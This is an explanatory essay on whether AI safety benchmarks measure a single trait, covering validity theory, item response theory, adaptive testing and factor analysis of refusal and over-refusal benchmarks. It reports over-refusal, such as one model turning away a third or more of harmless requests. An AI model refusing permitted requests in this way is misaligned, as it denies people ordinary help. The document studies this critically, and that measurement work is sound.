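# Do safety benchmarks measure the same thing across harm domains and phrasings?

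## Safety benchmarks and the idea of a single measured trait

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use it to find out how a language model behaves when people ask for something harmful, ask for something harmless that looks harmful, or nudge the model towards a false or prejudiced statement. Developers quote the results when they release a model, and buyers and regulators read them. Many benchmarks sort their prompts into harm domains, such as cybercrime, privacy and copyright, and then report one average. The average summarises a model's scores on those prompts, but it is a separate question whether it also measures one underlying quality, so that a model with a higher average is safer in general. Psychometrics, the study of how tests measure people, has addressed such questions since the early twentieth century, and researchers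 have recently begun to apply its methods to language models.

A hypothetical model might pass 86% of a benchmark's cybercrime prompts and 50% of its privacy prompts. The privacy prompts may be harder to refuse, because a request for someone's home address looks more ordinary than a request for ransomware. Or refusing them may depend on a different trait that the model's training did little to develop. Or the scoring may be stricter for privacy, so that a hedged partial answer fails there but counts as a refusal on a cybercrime prompt.

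With equal numbers of prompts in the two domains, the model averages 68%, but how useful that average is depends on which explanation holds. If the privacy prompts are simply harder tests of the same trait, 68% is a fair summary. If they measure a second trait, another model that scores 60% on cybercrime and 76% on privacy would have the same average but pose quite different risks in deployment. If the scoring is at fault, a different scoring rule would shrink the gap between the domains without any change in the model.

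If a model scores lower on privacy than on cybercrime, those two percentages cannot show whether the privacy items are harder, are scored more strictly, or measure a second trait. Testing for a second trait requires a response matrix, a table of which models passed which items, where an item is a prompt together with its scoring rule. If privacy is only harder, the models that do best on cybercrime should generally also do best on privacy, though with lower scores. If there is a second trait, the two rankings can differ. Uniformly strict scoring of privacy answers produces the same pattern in the matrix as prompts that are hard to refuse, and only rescoring the same answers can distinguish the two.

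### From prompts to a pass rate

HarmBench is a widely used benchmark of 400 prompts, each meant to draw out a harmful behaviour. In their psychometric audit of the benchmark, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) kept 398 of them: 100 on copyright, 67 on cybercrime, 65 on misinformation, 63 on illegal activities, 56 on chemical or biological harm, 25 on harassment and 22 on general harm. A plain average over these prompts gives copyright four times the weight of harassment only because there are four times as many copyright prompts.

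Each model answers every prompt, and a judge decides whether each answer counts as safe. The judge may be a simple program, a trained classifier or another language model. On HELM Safety, a leaderboard that includes HarmBench, two language models grade each answer on a five-point scale. The leaderboard averages the two grades, then averages across prompts to get a HarmBench score and across five benchmarks to get one score for the model. Stewart and colleagues needed a pass or fail for their own analysis, so they passed an answer only if both judges gave it the top grade. The average pass rate on HarmBench under this rule was 67%, and a looser cut-off could only have raised it.

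AIR 2024, another refusal benchmark, takes its domains from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. Language models wrote most of its prompts, and people reviewed them. A single judge, GPT-4o, scores each answer 0 for harmful compliance, 0.5 for an ambiguous response and 1 for a refusal. A model's refusal rate is the share of its answers that score 1. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the rates by domain for twenty models, most of them from 2024, and some of the differences are more extreme than in the invented example. Claude 3 Opus refused 98% of the self-harm prompts and 69% of the sexual-content prompts, while DBRX Instruct refused fewer of the self-harm prompts (28%) than of the sexual-content prompts (39%). A reversal like this suggests that the domains differ in more than difficulty. It doesn't prove it, because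 the order can also reverse when both domains depend on the same trait, if the pass rate rises faster with the trait in one domain than in the other.

Refusal is only one of the behaviours that go under the name of safety, and the main kinds of benchmark reward different things:

- On a refusal benchmark, a model passes by declining a harmful request.
- On an over-refusal benchmark, it passes by answering a harmless request that resembles a harmful one.
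- On a truthfulness benchmark, it passes by avoiding false statements, including popular misconceptions.
- On a bias benchmark, it passes by not falling back on a stereotype where the prompt gives no grounds for a conclusion.

One bias item that Yu and colleagues quote describes a doctor's two patients, one slim and one obese, and asks which of them has had healthy habits lately. The prompt doesn't contain the answer, so a model that names the slim patient is relying on prejudice. It is not obvious why a model that is good at noticing this should also be more likely to refuse requests for ransomware. Scores for refusal and over-refusal can even conflict, since a model that declines every request gets full marks for refusing harmful ones and none for avoiding over-refusal.

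### Constructs, traits and what makes a score valid

A construct is a theoretical attribute that someone proposes and wants a score to measure, such as the tendency to refuse harmful requests. A trait is an unobserved quantity that analysts estimate from the response matrix to account for differences in what models pass. Many papers call it "ability", even when the behaviour is refusal. A dimension is just the statistical axis along which models vary. Stewart and colleagues rightly distinguish constructs from dimensions. An axis might track refusal, but it might also track the length of a model's answers or how well the model follows an embedded story, and the statistical analysis alone can't establish which.

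A trait in this sense also describes differences among the particular models whose answers were analyzed, and it need not be a mechanism inside any one of them. Similarly, *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment* (Hathcoat, 2013) notes that the five standard personality factors may account for variation between people without existing within any single person.

Psychometricians disagree about when a score measures its construct, and two accounts matter most here. The blunter one comes from Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), who argue in *The concept of validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the results. On this view, whether a test is valid doesn't depend on what anyone has shown so far, and correlations alone cannot establish it. Ramminger and Jacobs (2024), in *Primacy of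 theory?*, explain that if the attribute causes the answers, it must do so somewhere in the process of answering, so the tester needs a theory of that process. They also retell an argument that a metre stick is still a valid measure of length when all the rods it measures are the same length, even though the readings don't vary and so correlate with nothing. Similarly, a benchmark that every current model passes no longer distinguishes between those models, but it might still measure refusal well in weaker ones.

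Refusal is a better candidate for being treated as a single trait than safety in general. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, so there is an identifiable process that could have produced a real disposition. Stewart and colleagues chose refusal as their test case for that reason. Training might still have produced several narrower dispositions, such as one for weapons and another for copyright.

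Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats validity as a property of a proposed interpretation or use of test scores, not of the test itself. Validating one means writing down the chain of inferences from answers to conclusion and checking each link. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to this framework, lists four links. For the invented model's 50% on privacy, the first is that the judge's verdicts on the answers have to be right (scoring). The prompts also have to represent other privacy prompts that the makers might have written (generalisation). Behaviour on the test has to resemble behaviour with real users (extrapolation). Finally, any decision based on the score, such as keeping the model away from customer records, has to be sensible (implications). Kane argues that ambitious claims need more support than modest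 ones, and that support for an interpretation does not also justify a use.

The testing profession's official *Standards* take this broader view. They define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores for proposed uses (quoted in Shepard 2016, *Evaluating test validity*). Philosophers have raised other objections to the causal account. *Measuring the Nonexistent* (Zhao 2023) points out that scientists routinely measure constructs whose reality they doubt, and argues that validation should come first, with claims that a construct exists made only where they prove scientifically useful. *Valid for What?* casts doubt on the idea that a causal link between attribute and result could hold regardless of context. In one of Zhao's examples, premedical students drop the humanities to raise their scores on the medical-school admission test, which makes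 the test worse at picking good medical students. A developer who trains a model against a public benchmark could make the benchmark less valid in the same way.

The two accounts differ less in practice than they seem to. Hathcoat observes that someone who follows Kane can adopt the causal claim as one interpretation among others and test it. The evidence needed to support a safety score depends mostly on what someone claims the score shows. Saying that a model passed 68% of a set of prompts requires little beyond sound scoring, but saying that it has a stronger tendency to refuse harmful requests than another model requires a single tendency behind the answers. Under either account, evidence of two or more traits would undercut that second claim. Kane's framework also allows a buyer to defend a weighted mix of several traits as useful for a particular decision, without claiming that the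 mix is one attribute.

### Which question fits which comparison

Asking whether a benchmark "measures the same thing" across domains, developers, languages and wordings raises several questions, which require different statistics.

Harm domains contain different prompts, so privacy and cybercrime results cannot be compared item by item, and a lower pass rate on privacy is not in itself a defect. Tests of dimensionality examine how many traits are needed to account for the whole response matrix. If one trait is enough, the domains are easier and harder parts of a single scale. These tests have to allow for each item's difficulty. Item response theory does this with a family of equations that place models and items on a common scale.

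Models from different developers answer identical items, so their results can be checked for measurement invariance, which means that models with the same trait level have the same chance of passing an item, whoever built them. One company's models may well be safer overall. Psychometricians call a true difference of this kind impact, and it is compatible with invariance. Invariance fails when equally safe models from two companies pass a particular item at different rates, which is called differential item functioning. To look for it, an analyst matches the models on the trait and then compares them item by item.

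Languages can be treated in the same way, as conditions under which models answer nominally the same items. But a Hindi version of an English prompt is the same item only if the translator preserved both the request and its force, so a failure of invariance can come from the translation as easily as from the model.

Rewordings of a request are alternative forms of one test item. If the score reflects how the model treats the request, a polite and a curt version of the same question about lock-picking should be interchangeable, meaning equally difficult and equally good at separating safer models from less safe ones. An average over many prompts can hide differences between the forms, because a model's higher score on one rewording may offset its lower score on another.

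The questions overlap in one case. If privacy is a second trait and one developer's models are strong in it, an analyst who matches models on the overall score will find privacy items that seem to favour that developer, because the analyst wrongly assumed a single trait. That is a reason to settle the number of traits early. Deciding whether a gap between groups reflects real behaviour or a flawed item takes further evidence about the items.

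### How often benchmark makers check

As far as anyone can tell, safety benchmarks do not often measure the same thing across harm domains and phrasings. In the largest review, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts read 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers intended, though the reviewers set a generous standard and accepted, for instance, an argument that the tasks resembled real work. About a third (35.2%) compared their results with those of similar benchmarks, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. In 61.2% of the articles, the thing being measured was described as a composite with parts, so the makers often doubted that it was one thing.

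These figures are only indirect evidence about safety benchmarks. Alignment benchmarks, the nearest category, made up 8.1% of the sample, and Bean and colleagues single them out as often having contested targets such as "harmlessness". Agreement between reviewers was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so the decimal places in the figures mean little. The reviewers' questions covered definitions, data, metrics and results, but not invariance or the number of traits a benchmark measures.

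Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. In 79% of them, the main or only measure was a pass-or-fail rate. The review found that 81% tested only risks that the makers had defined in advance, and 38% tied their definitions to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. The makers of 94% acknowledged some uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer, but few tried the same prompts in different wordings. Yu and colleagues do not treat safety as a single concept, and they criticize HarmBench for combining diverse harms into one attack success rate. They used measurement theory to interpret the benchmarks but did not code measurement properties exhaustively, and they ask readers to treat their counts as indicative. Neither review reports what share of safety benchmarks had makers who tested for a single trait before reporting a single score. That share is probably tiny, given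 that five in six benchmarks in the broader review used no statistical comparison.

Published safety results are hard to pool because organisations use different judges, allow attackers different numbers of attempts, and report different things. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveyed 373 studies and found no multidimensional safety protocol applied consistently across the leading models.

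Comparisons between benchmarks give some reason to doubt that those sharing a safety label measure a single trait. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) groups 56 benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure and tests how closely benchmarks in the same group agree on the ranking of models. It uses the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and negative when they run in opposite directions. Benchmarks of the same capability agreed consistently, but benchmarks that share the label of refusal, safety detection or bias often had correlations near zero or below. The paper suggests that many safety concepts may have several dimensions, and does not treat the low correlations as proof that the benchmarks are badly built. Low correlations could also arise from judges with different standards, or from benchmarks so easy that the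 top models differ only by noise. Model rankings on whole benchmarks cannot distinguish these explanations.

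## Item response theory: separating a model's safety from a prompt's difficulty

A pass rate depends on both how safe the model is and how hard the prompts are. Evaluators often save money by running only part of a benchmark, and the average then depends on which questions they ran (*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, 2025). Item response theory separates the two influences by giving each model a number for its trait level and each item one or more numbers of its own. An equation called a response model, which is distinct from the language model being tested, uses these numbers to calculate the chance that the model passes the item. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, class these equations as latent factor models, which explain observed answers by quantities that are not directly observed.

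### From one parameter to several

The simplest version is the one-parameter or Rasch model:

P = σ(θ − b)

P is the chance that the model passes the item. θ (theta) is the model's level on the trait, and b is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. For example, 0 becomes 50%, 2 becomes 88% and −2 becomes 12%. The chance of passing forms an S-shaped curve when plotted against θ. It is close to zero for models far below b, rises fastest at b, where it crosses 50%, and levels off just under 100%. A harder item has the same curve shifted to the right.

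Since all the curves have the same shape, the number of prompts a model passes is all we need from its answers to estimate θ. Two models that each pass 60 of the same 100 prompts get the same estimate, even if they pass different ones. *Models*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives this property as one reason for the Rasch model's special status in measurement. The property would also justify ranking models by their pass rates.

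The two-parameter model adds discrimination, a:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

A larger a makes the curve steeper around b. When a is 4, moving θ from half a unit below b to half a unit above it raises the chance of passing from 12% to 88%. When a is 1.2, the same move raises it only from 35% to 65%. The estimate of θ now depends on a total that weights each pass by the item's discrimination, a.

A single trait can produce the opening example. Suppose the model has θ = 1, every prompt has a = 1.2, the cybercrime prompts have b = −0.5 and the privacy prompts have b = 1. For cybercrime, a(θ − b) is 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8, and the model passes 86% of the time. For privacy, it is 1.2 × 0 = 0, and the model passes 50% of the time. The 36-point gap comes entirely from difficulty. But two traits could produce the same percentages. If both sets of prompts had b = −0.5, a model at 1 on a cybercrime trait and −0.5 on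 a privacy trait would also pass 86% and 50% of the time.

Other models' answers can show whether one trait is enough to explain the results. The rival model in the opening example passed 60% of the cybercrime prompts. With one trait and the difficulties above, that gives it a θ of about −0.16, so it should pass about 20% of the privacy prompts, but it passed 76%. Changing the discriminations doesn't remove the mismatch, because the rival did worse than the first model on cybercrime and better on privacy. If the chance of passing rises with θ in both domains, the rival's θ would have to be both lower and higher than the first model's.

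The real reversal on AIR 2024 is less telling, because Claude 3 Opus refused more than DBRX Instruct in both domains. If each domain is treated as one large item, a single trait can reproduce all four refusal rates, provided self-harm discriminates nearly four times as sharply as sexual content. That ratio is large but not implausible, since *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted response models to eight safety benchmarks and found that discriminations varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark.

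Some models pass an item for reasons unrelated to the trait. The three-parameter model allows for this with a floor, c:

P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b))

On a multiple-choice question with four options, guessing gives a floor of about 25%. At θ = b, the chance of passing is then halfway between the floor and 100%, or 62.5% rather than 50%. Refusal prompts don't involve guessing, but a lenient judge can also create a floor by passing some answers however harmful the model tends to be. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest this explanation for HarmBench, the only one of their eight benchmarks where adding a floor improved the fit, though it did so on only one of two standard criteria. A four-parameter model also lowers the ceiling, to allow for items that even the best models sometimes fail by accident, but this didn't improve the fit on any of the eight benchmarks.

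They therefore kept the two-parameter model. On HarmBench, though, Stewart and colleagues found that when they assumed a single trait, the one-parameter model predicted withheld answers better than the two-parameter model (an average error, or log-loss, of 0.330 against 0.470). The two-parameter model includes the one-parameter model as a special case, so it can only predict worse if the fitting procedure failed to find good parameter values or fit noise in the answers of 81 models. The result doesn't show that all HarmBench items separate safer models from less safe ones equally well.

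When there may be several traits, the multidimensional form adds up a term for each:

P = σ(a₁(θ₁ − b₁) + a₂(θ₂ − b₂) + …)

Each model has one θ per trait, and each item has one discrimination per trait, which is zero if the trait doesn't matter for that item. Comparing versions with different numbers of terms is one way to test how many traits a benchmark needs. Because the terms add, a high level on one trait can make up for a low level on another, which isn't always plausible for safety prompts. For example, if a long story hides a request for malware, a strong tendency to refuse can't make up for failing to detect the request.

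### What the equations assume

All of the single-trait versions above assume that the chance of passing never falls as the trait rises. A wrong answer key is enough to break this assumption. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) tested 114 models on seven benchmarks of multiple-choice questions and preference judgements, and looked for items that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. Of the 200 clearest cases, 95% had the wrong answer marked as correct, according to a language model that weighed the judgements of several strong models.

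A model can also pass a refusal prompt because it is too weak to understand the request. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that responded to harmful requests in some languages with repetitive filler or descriptions of images that didn't exist. The judge counted these answers as safe, although the models had not understood the requests. The paper calls this "safety-by-failure". The trait may partly reflect general competence when the cohort runs from very weak to very strong models. If so, the curve for such a prompt starts high, drops for models that can understand the request, and rises again for models that have also been trained to refuse it.

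Fitting software can hide these failures. Analysts often require discrimination to be positive, so a falling curve comes out nearly flat. The item then looks uninformative, even though safer models do worse on it.

The other main assumption is local independence, which means that among models with the same θ, passing one item should not change the chance of passing another. The chance of passing both is then the product of the two chances. HarmBench's copyright prompts could easily violate this assumption. Stewart and colleagues argue that whether a model reproduces protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training. A model that had memorised a book might fail every prompt about it, while another model with the same tendency to refuse passed them all.

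Dependence between items makes the results look more certain than they are. If a benchmark contains ten near-copies of one prompt, the response model counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence, and the standard error comes out about a third of what it should be. Analysts can check for this with Yen's Q3, which subtracts the response model's predictions from the answers and correlates the remainders for each pair of items. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found little dependence in capability benchmarks. About 1% of item pairs exceeded a common threshold of 0.20 on ARC and HellaSwag, and 0.2% on the mathematics test GSM8K. Dependence may be more common in safety benchmarks. AIR 2024 has about 18 prompts for each of its 314 fine-grained risk categories, and prompts written for the same narrow category are likely to resemble each other.

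### When too much refusal is also a fault

A rising curve suits a trait that a model can't have too much of. A tendency to refuse isn't like that, since a model with too little of it helps criminals and one with too much turns away people with ordinary questions. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a response model for such tendencies, which they call propensities. Each item has an ideal band, from a lower limit b₁ to an upper limit b₂, and the chance of passing is highest in the middle:

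P = A × σ(a′(θ − b₁)) × σ(a′(b₂ − θ))

The first logistic term rises as θ passes the lower limit, and the second falls as θ passes the upper limit, so the curve is hill-shaped. The constant A = 1/σ(a′r)², where r is half the width of the band, sets the peak at 100%. The slope a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 is steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the chance of passing at about 50% at either limit. If the upper limit is infinite, the curve never falls and the equation becomes the ordinary two-parameter model. Psychometricians had already developed similar "unfolding" models for attitude surveys, where a person can reject a moderate statement because their own view lies on either side of it.

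Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and a pass requires a clear warning without a recipe for toxic gas. If the band runs from −1 to 2 and a = 1, a model at 0.5 always passes. A model at −2 and a model at 3 each pass about 14% of the time, but the first fails by revealing too much and the second by refusing to answer. The pass rate on prompts like this can't distinguish the two, but the two-sided model can if different items have different bands.

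Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and a tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge, but not refusal. They wrote about 250 items for each propensity, had GPT-4.1 rate the limits of every item's band against a written rubric, and used system prompts to push twelve models toward seven levels of each propensity. The estimated θ usually tracked the prompted level, with a correlation of 0.9 or higher in 37 of 48 combinations of model and propensity, though it was only 0.12 for one model's introversion. They also added propensity ratings to a classifier that predicted which questions a model would get right. This raised the classifier's accuracy on unseen benchmarks by 0.019, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On benchmarks it had trained on, the gain was indistinguishable from zero.

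The approach depends heavily on rating the bands correctly. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) extended it to 28 propensities, again not including refusal, and checked whether a language model could recover the limits that the item generator had intended. The model matched both limits exactly for 30.5% of the items and came within one level on both for 83.2%, on a scale with only seven levels. Each new item has a limit within the scale on at most one side, so it can detect too much or too little of a propensity, but not both.

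Existing safety benchmarks work in much the same way, because a refusal prompt penalises only compliance and an over-refusal prompt penalises only refusal. An analyst can put both on one scale of strictness, where the chance of passing rises with θ for harmful prompts and falls for harmless ones. A sensible model then sits in the middle. The results of *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which paired harmful prompts with harmless twins, broadly fit such a scale. GPT-OSS-20B refused between 32% and 45% of the harmless twins, more permissive models were easier to attack outside English, and a few models, including Qwen3.5-27B on HarmBench, largely avoided both faults. A single strictness scale breaks down if one model complies with more harmful requests than another and also refuses more harmless ones. That model is worse at telling the two kinds of request apart, which would be a second trait,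 separate from strictness.

### Estimating the parameters, and why zero means nothing

The analyst has to estimate every θ, a and b from the response matrix alone. For any set of parameter values, the equation gives the probability of each pass and fail in the matrix. Local independence lets the analyst multiply these probabilities to get the likelihood of the whole matrix, and a computer searches for the values that maximize it.

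Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used marginal maximum likelihood, a common method. It assumes that the models' trait levels follow a bell curve, averages over that distribution to estimate the items' parameters, and then estimates each model's θ from its own answers. They also used priors, which pull extreme estimates back towards ordinary values. Without priors, if an item happened to separate the safer half of a cohort perfectly from the rest, its estimated discrimination would grow without limit, because a steeper response curve would always fit better. This is a particular risk when there are few models.

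The data can't determine the scale's origin or unit. Adding 10 to every θ and every b doesn't change the predictions, because the differences between θ and b stay the same. Doubling every θ and b while halving every a doesn't change the predictions either. Land and Bikel follow the usual practice of setting the mean of θ in the cohort to about 0 and its standard deviation to about 1.

A model with θ = 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the average of the models in that study. Zero is that average, not a boundary between safe and unsafe. If next year's cohort is safer, a model whose behaviour hasn't changed will get a lower θ. Estimates from two studies are comparable only if their scales are linked, for instance through anchor items.

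### Which prompts carry information

Some prompts reveal much more about a model than others. In the two-parameter model, the information that an item provides about θ is

I = a²P(1 − P)

P(1 − P) is largest when P is 50%, and it shrinks towards zero as passing or failing becomes certain. In the opening example, where a = 1.2, each privacy prompt provides 0.36 units of information and each cybercrime prompt 0.18. A prompt that the model passes 98% of the time provides only 0.03, so about thirteen of them provide as much information as one privacy prompt. Doubling the discrimination quadruples the information at the same pass rate.

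Information adds up across items, and the standard error of θ is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. Fifty of the privacy prompts would give a standard error of 0.24, and fifty of the cybercrime prompts 0.34. Fifty prompts with a 98% pass rate would give 0.84, almost as large as the cohort's standard deviation.

Many safety prompts do little to tell models apart because nearly all models give the same result. Land and Bikel discarded 1,685 of their 20,986 items because every generative model gave the same answer, and a large share of these were safety questions. On HELM Safety, Stewart and colleagues set aside three of the four datasets that might measure refusal because models passed 92% to 94% of the items on average. Such prompts may still be worth running, since a failure on one of them is alarming.

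An evaluator can also use the formula to test a model with fewer items. The evaluator starts with a rough estimate of θ, gives the model the most informative item for that estimate, updates the estimate based on the answer, and repeats. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applied this adaptive method to capability benchmarks.

### Six safety benchmarks and how few prompts they need

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied the adaptive method to safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. They took existing results for four benchmarks from HELM Safety: HarmBench, AIR 2024, SimpleSafetyTests (100 plainly harmful requests) and Anthropic Red Team (1,000 human-written hostile conversations). They also ran 29 models on two multiple-choice tests, SafetyBench and the biology part of WMDP. They used only English prompts, scored every answer as safe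 or unsafe, and fitted a separate two-parameter, single-trait model to each benchmark.

To test the method, they repeatedly held out ten models at random and estimated the item parameters from the rest. They then ranked the ten using a small number of adaptively chosen items and calculated the Spearman correlation between this ranking and the one from the full benchmark. The table gives the number of items at which the adaptive method first reached a correlation of 0.90, and the correlation for the same number of randomly chosen items. The spread of discrimination is its standard deviation divided by its mean.

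| Benchmark | Models | Items | Spread of discrimination | Adaptive items needed | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 0.92 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 0.61 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 0.46 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 0.69 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 0.97 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
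| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | 0.93 | not reached by 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

In AIR 2024, SafetyBench and WMDP, most items barely separate models and a few separate them sharply. The ability to separate models is spread more evenly across the items in SimpleSafetyTests, but nearly all items in that benchmark and in Anthropic Red Team are easy for these models. Spagliardi and colleagues report these figures for whole benchmarks, not for individual harm categories, so their results don't show whether privacy prompts, for example, are harder than cybercrime prompts or separate models less well. They also caution that the item parameters depend on the models tested and are not fixed properties of the prompts.

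The evidence that the response model fits is weaker than it looks. The estimated θ ranked models almost exactly as the plain pass rate did (correlations of 0.97 to 1.00), but this was almost inevitable because θ is a weighted count of the same passes. The predicted pass rate for each item was also close to the observed one, but giving every item its own difficulty parameter nearly guarantees this, even if the benchmark measures several traits. The paper acknowledges that safety may not be a single trait.

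They also argue that θ can separate models whose pass rates are all near the ceiling. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models passed more than 95% of the items, yet their θ ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Models with pass rates of 0.957 and 0.999 can be almost five units apart, but on 1,000 items those rates amount to 43 failures and 1. Because that gap depends on only about forty answers, a few mistakes by the judge could greatly change the θ of a model near the top.

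The savings hold on most of the benchmarks, but they don't show that a benchmark measures safety. On WMDP, the "safe" answer is the wrong one, because a correct answer reveals knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. A high θ may only mean that the model knows little biology. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptive items could rank models well on HarmBench, which rewards refusing (correlations of 0.92 to 0.94), and equally well on OR-Bench-Hard, an over-refusal benchmark that rewards answering.

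The results on random items are more informative about harm domains. On AIR 2024, scoring the models on 38 randomly chosen prompts put them in a similar order to the full benchmark (correlation 0.93), although those prompts could cover at most 38 of its 314 risk categories. Models that refuse more in some categories must therefore tend to refuse more in the others. This supports a strong common trait but doesn't rule out smaller, separate ones, because a cohort that mixes very lax and very strict models would produce a high correlation even if they existed.

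SafetyBench is the exception. With 3,000 items, adaptive selection gave a correlation of only 0.82, compared with 0.97 for random selection. Random items did just as well when Spagliardi and colleagues scored them with the response model, so the problem must be the adaptive method's choice of items rather than the scoring. SafetyBench covers seven categories. If these involve several traits, a method based on a single trait will favour items that best distinguish models on the dominant one, while a random sample keeps the original mix. Noisy parameter estimates could also be the cause, since each fit used only 19 models to estimate the parameters of more than 11,000 items.

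## How many traits a set of safety benchmarks measures

Spagliardi and colleagues assumed that safety benchmarks target different harms and not one shared competence, so they did not check whether a model's results on one benchmark predict its results on another. Factor analysis can test that assumption by looking for a small number of traits that could account for the correlations between models' scores on different benchmarks.

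### From correlations to factors

Factor analysis divides the variation in each benchmark's scores into a part shared with other benchmarks and a part specific to that benchmark, which includes noise. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies the method to language models, with models in place of test takers and tasks in place of test questions.

Each benchmark has a loading, λ, on each factor. With a single factor, the loading is the correlation between the benchmark and the factor, and the predicted correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings:

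r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂

Suppose two refusal benchmarks each have a loading of 0.94 on a single factor, and an over-refusal benchmark has a loading of −0.77. The refusal benchmarks should correlate with each other at 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.88, and each should correlate with the over-refusal benchmark at 0.94 × −0.77 = −0.72. If the observed correlations are close to these values, one factor is enough for all three. The over-refusal benchmark gives higher scores to models at the opposite end of the same trait, so its negative loading doesn't require a second factor.

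Squaring a benchmark's loading gives the share of its variance that the factor explains, which is 88% for each refusal benchmark and 59% for the over-refusal benchmark. The average is 79%.

When there are several factors, many different sets of loadings predict the same correlations. Analysts choose among them by rotating the factors, usually until each benchmark loads mainly on one factor. An oblique rotation also allows the factors to correlate with each other. Rotation makes the loadings easier to interpret, but every rotation fits equally well, so the correlations can't show that any one of them is correct.

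### Choosing the number of factors

Adding a factor never makes the fit worse, so analysts need a rule for when to stop. Eight benchmarks have only 28 correlations between them. A one-factor solution has eight loadings to reproduce those correlations. A three-factor solution has 21 that can vary freely, so it will usually fit the correlations closely whatever the benchmarks measure.

Horn's parallel analysis estimates how many factors a dataset contains by comparing it with random data. Each factor has an eigenvalue, which measures how much variance it captures, in units of one benchmark's variance. Random data also produce some large eigenvalues by chance, so the analyst generates many random tables of the same size and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds nearly all those of the same rank in the random tables. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*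 (2026) applied this method to 156 models and ten capability benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance, with every benchmark loading above 0.76. If safety were a single trait, a set of safety benchmarks should show a similar pattern.

The number of traits found can depend on how the analyst prepares the data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found five factors in BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Adjusting for model size lowered the largest eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34 and raised a sixth factor marginally above the noise.

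Fit indices measure how far the predicted correlations are from the observed ones, with some allowance for the number of loadings. The index RMSEA measures misfit, and values below 0.06 conventionally count as a close fit. The index CFI measures how much better the model fits than one that assumes the benchmarks are all unrelated, and values above 0.95 count as acceptable.

Analysts can also hide some of the answers, fit response models with different numbers of dimensions to the rest, and see which model best predicts the hidden answers. Adding a dimension that only captures noise won't improve these predictions. Stewart and colleagues used this method to reject a one-dimensional model for HarmBench alone.

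### Eight benchmarks and 134 models

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether safety benchmarks share a trait, using 192 language models and eight benchmarks. Their factor analysis covers the 134 models that had an answer and a valid verdict from the judge on every item. They fitted a two-parameter response model to each benchmark, which gave each language model eight trait estimates, and then analysed the correlations between these estimates using an oblique rotation.

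A single factor explained 47% of the variance in the benchmark-level estimates and fit poorly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explained 69%, but the CFI of 0.88 was still too low. Three factors explained 77%, with a CFI of 0.97. These percentages don't describe variation in the answers to individual prompts.

The table shows which benchmarks define each of the three factors and how each benchmark scores answers. The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark (AHB) tests whether refusals hold up under changes of style.

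| Factor | Benchmark | Listed as a test of | Judge | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | refusing harmful requests | language model | 296 |
| Refusal strictness | SORRY-Bench | refusing harmful requests | fine-tuned language model | 438 |
| Refusal strictness | AHB | refusing harmful requests | language model | 676 |
| Refusal strictness (reversed) | OR-Bench-Hard | answering harmless requests | language model | 1,318 |
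| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | truthful answers | text-similarity score | 817 |
| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | refusing harmful requests | classifier | 802 |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | refusing harmful requests | string matching | 520 |
| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | contextual harm | string matching | 200 |

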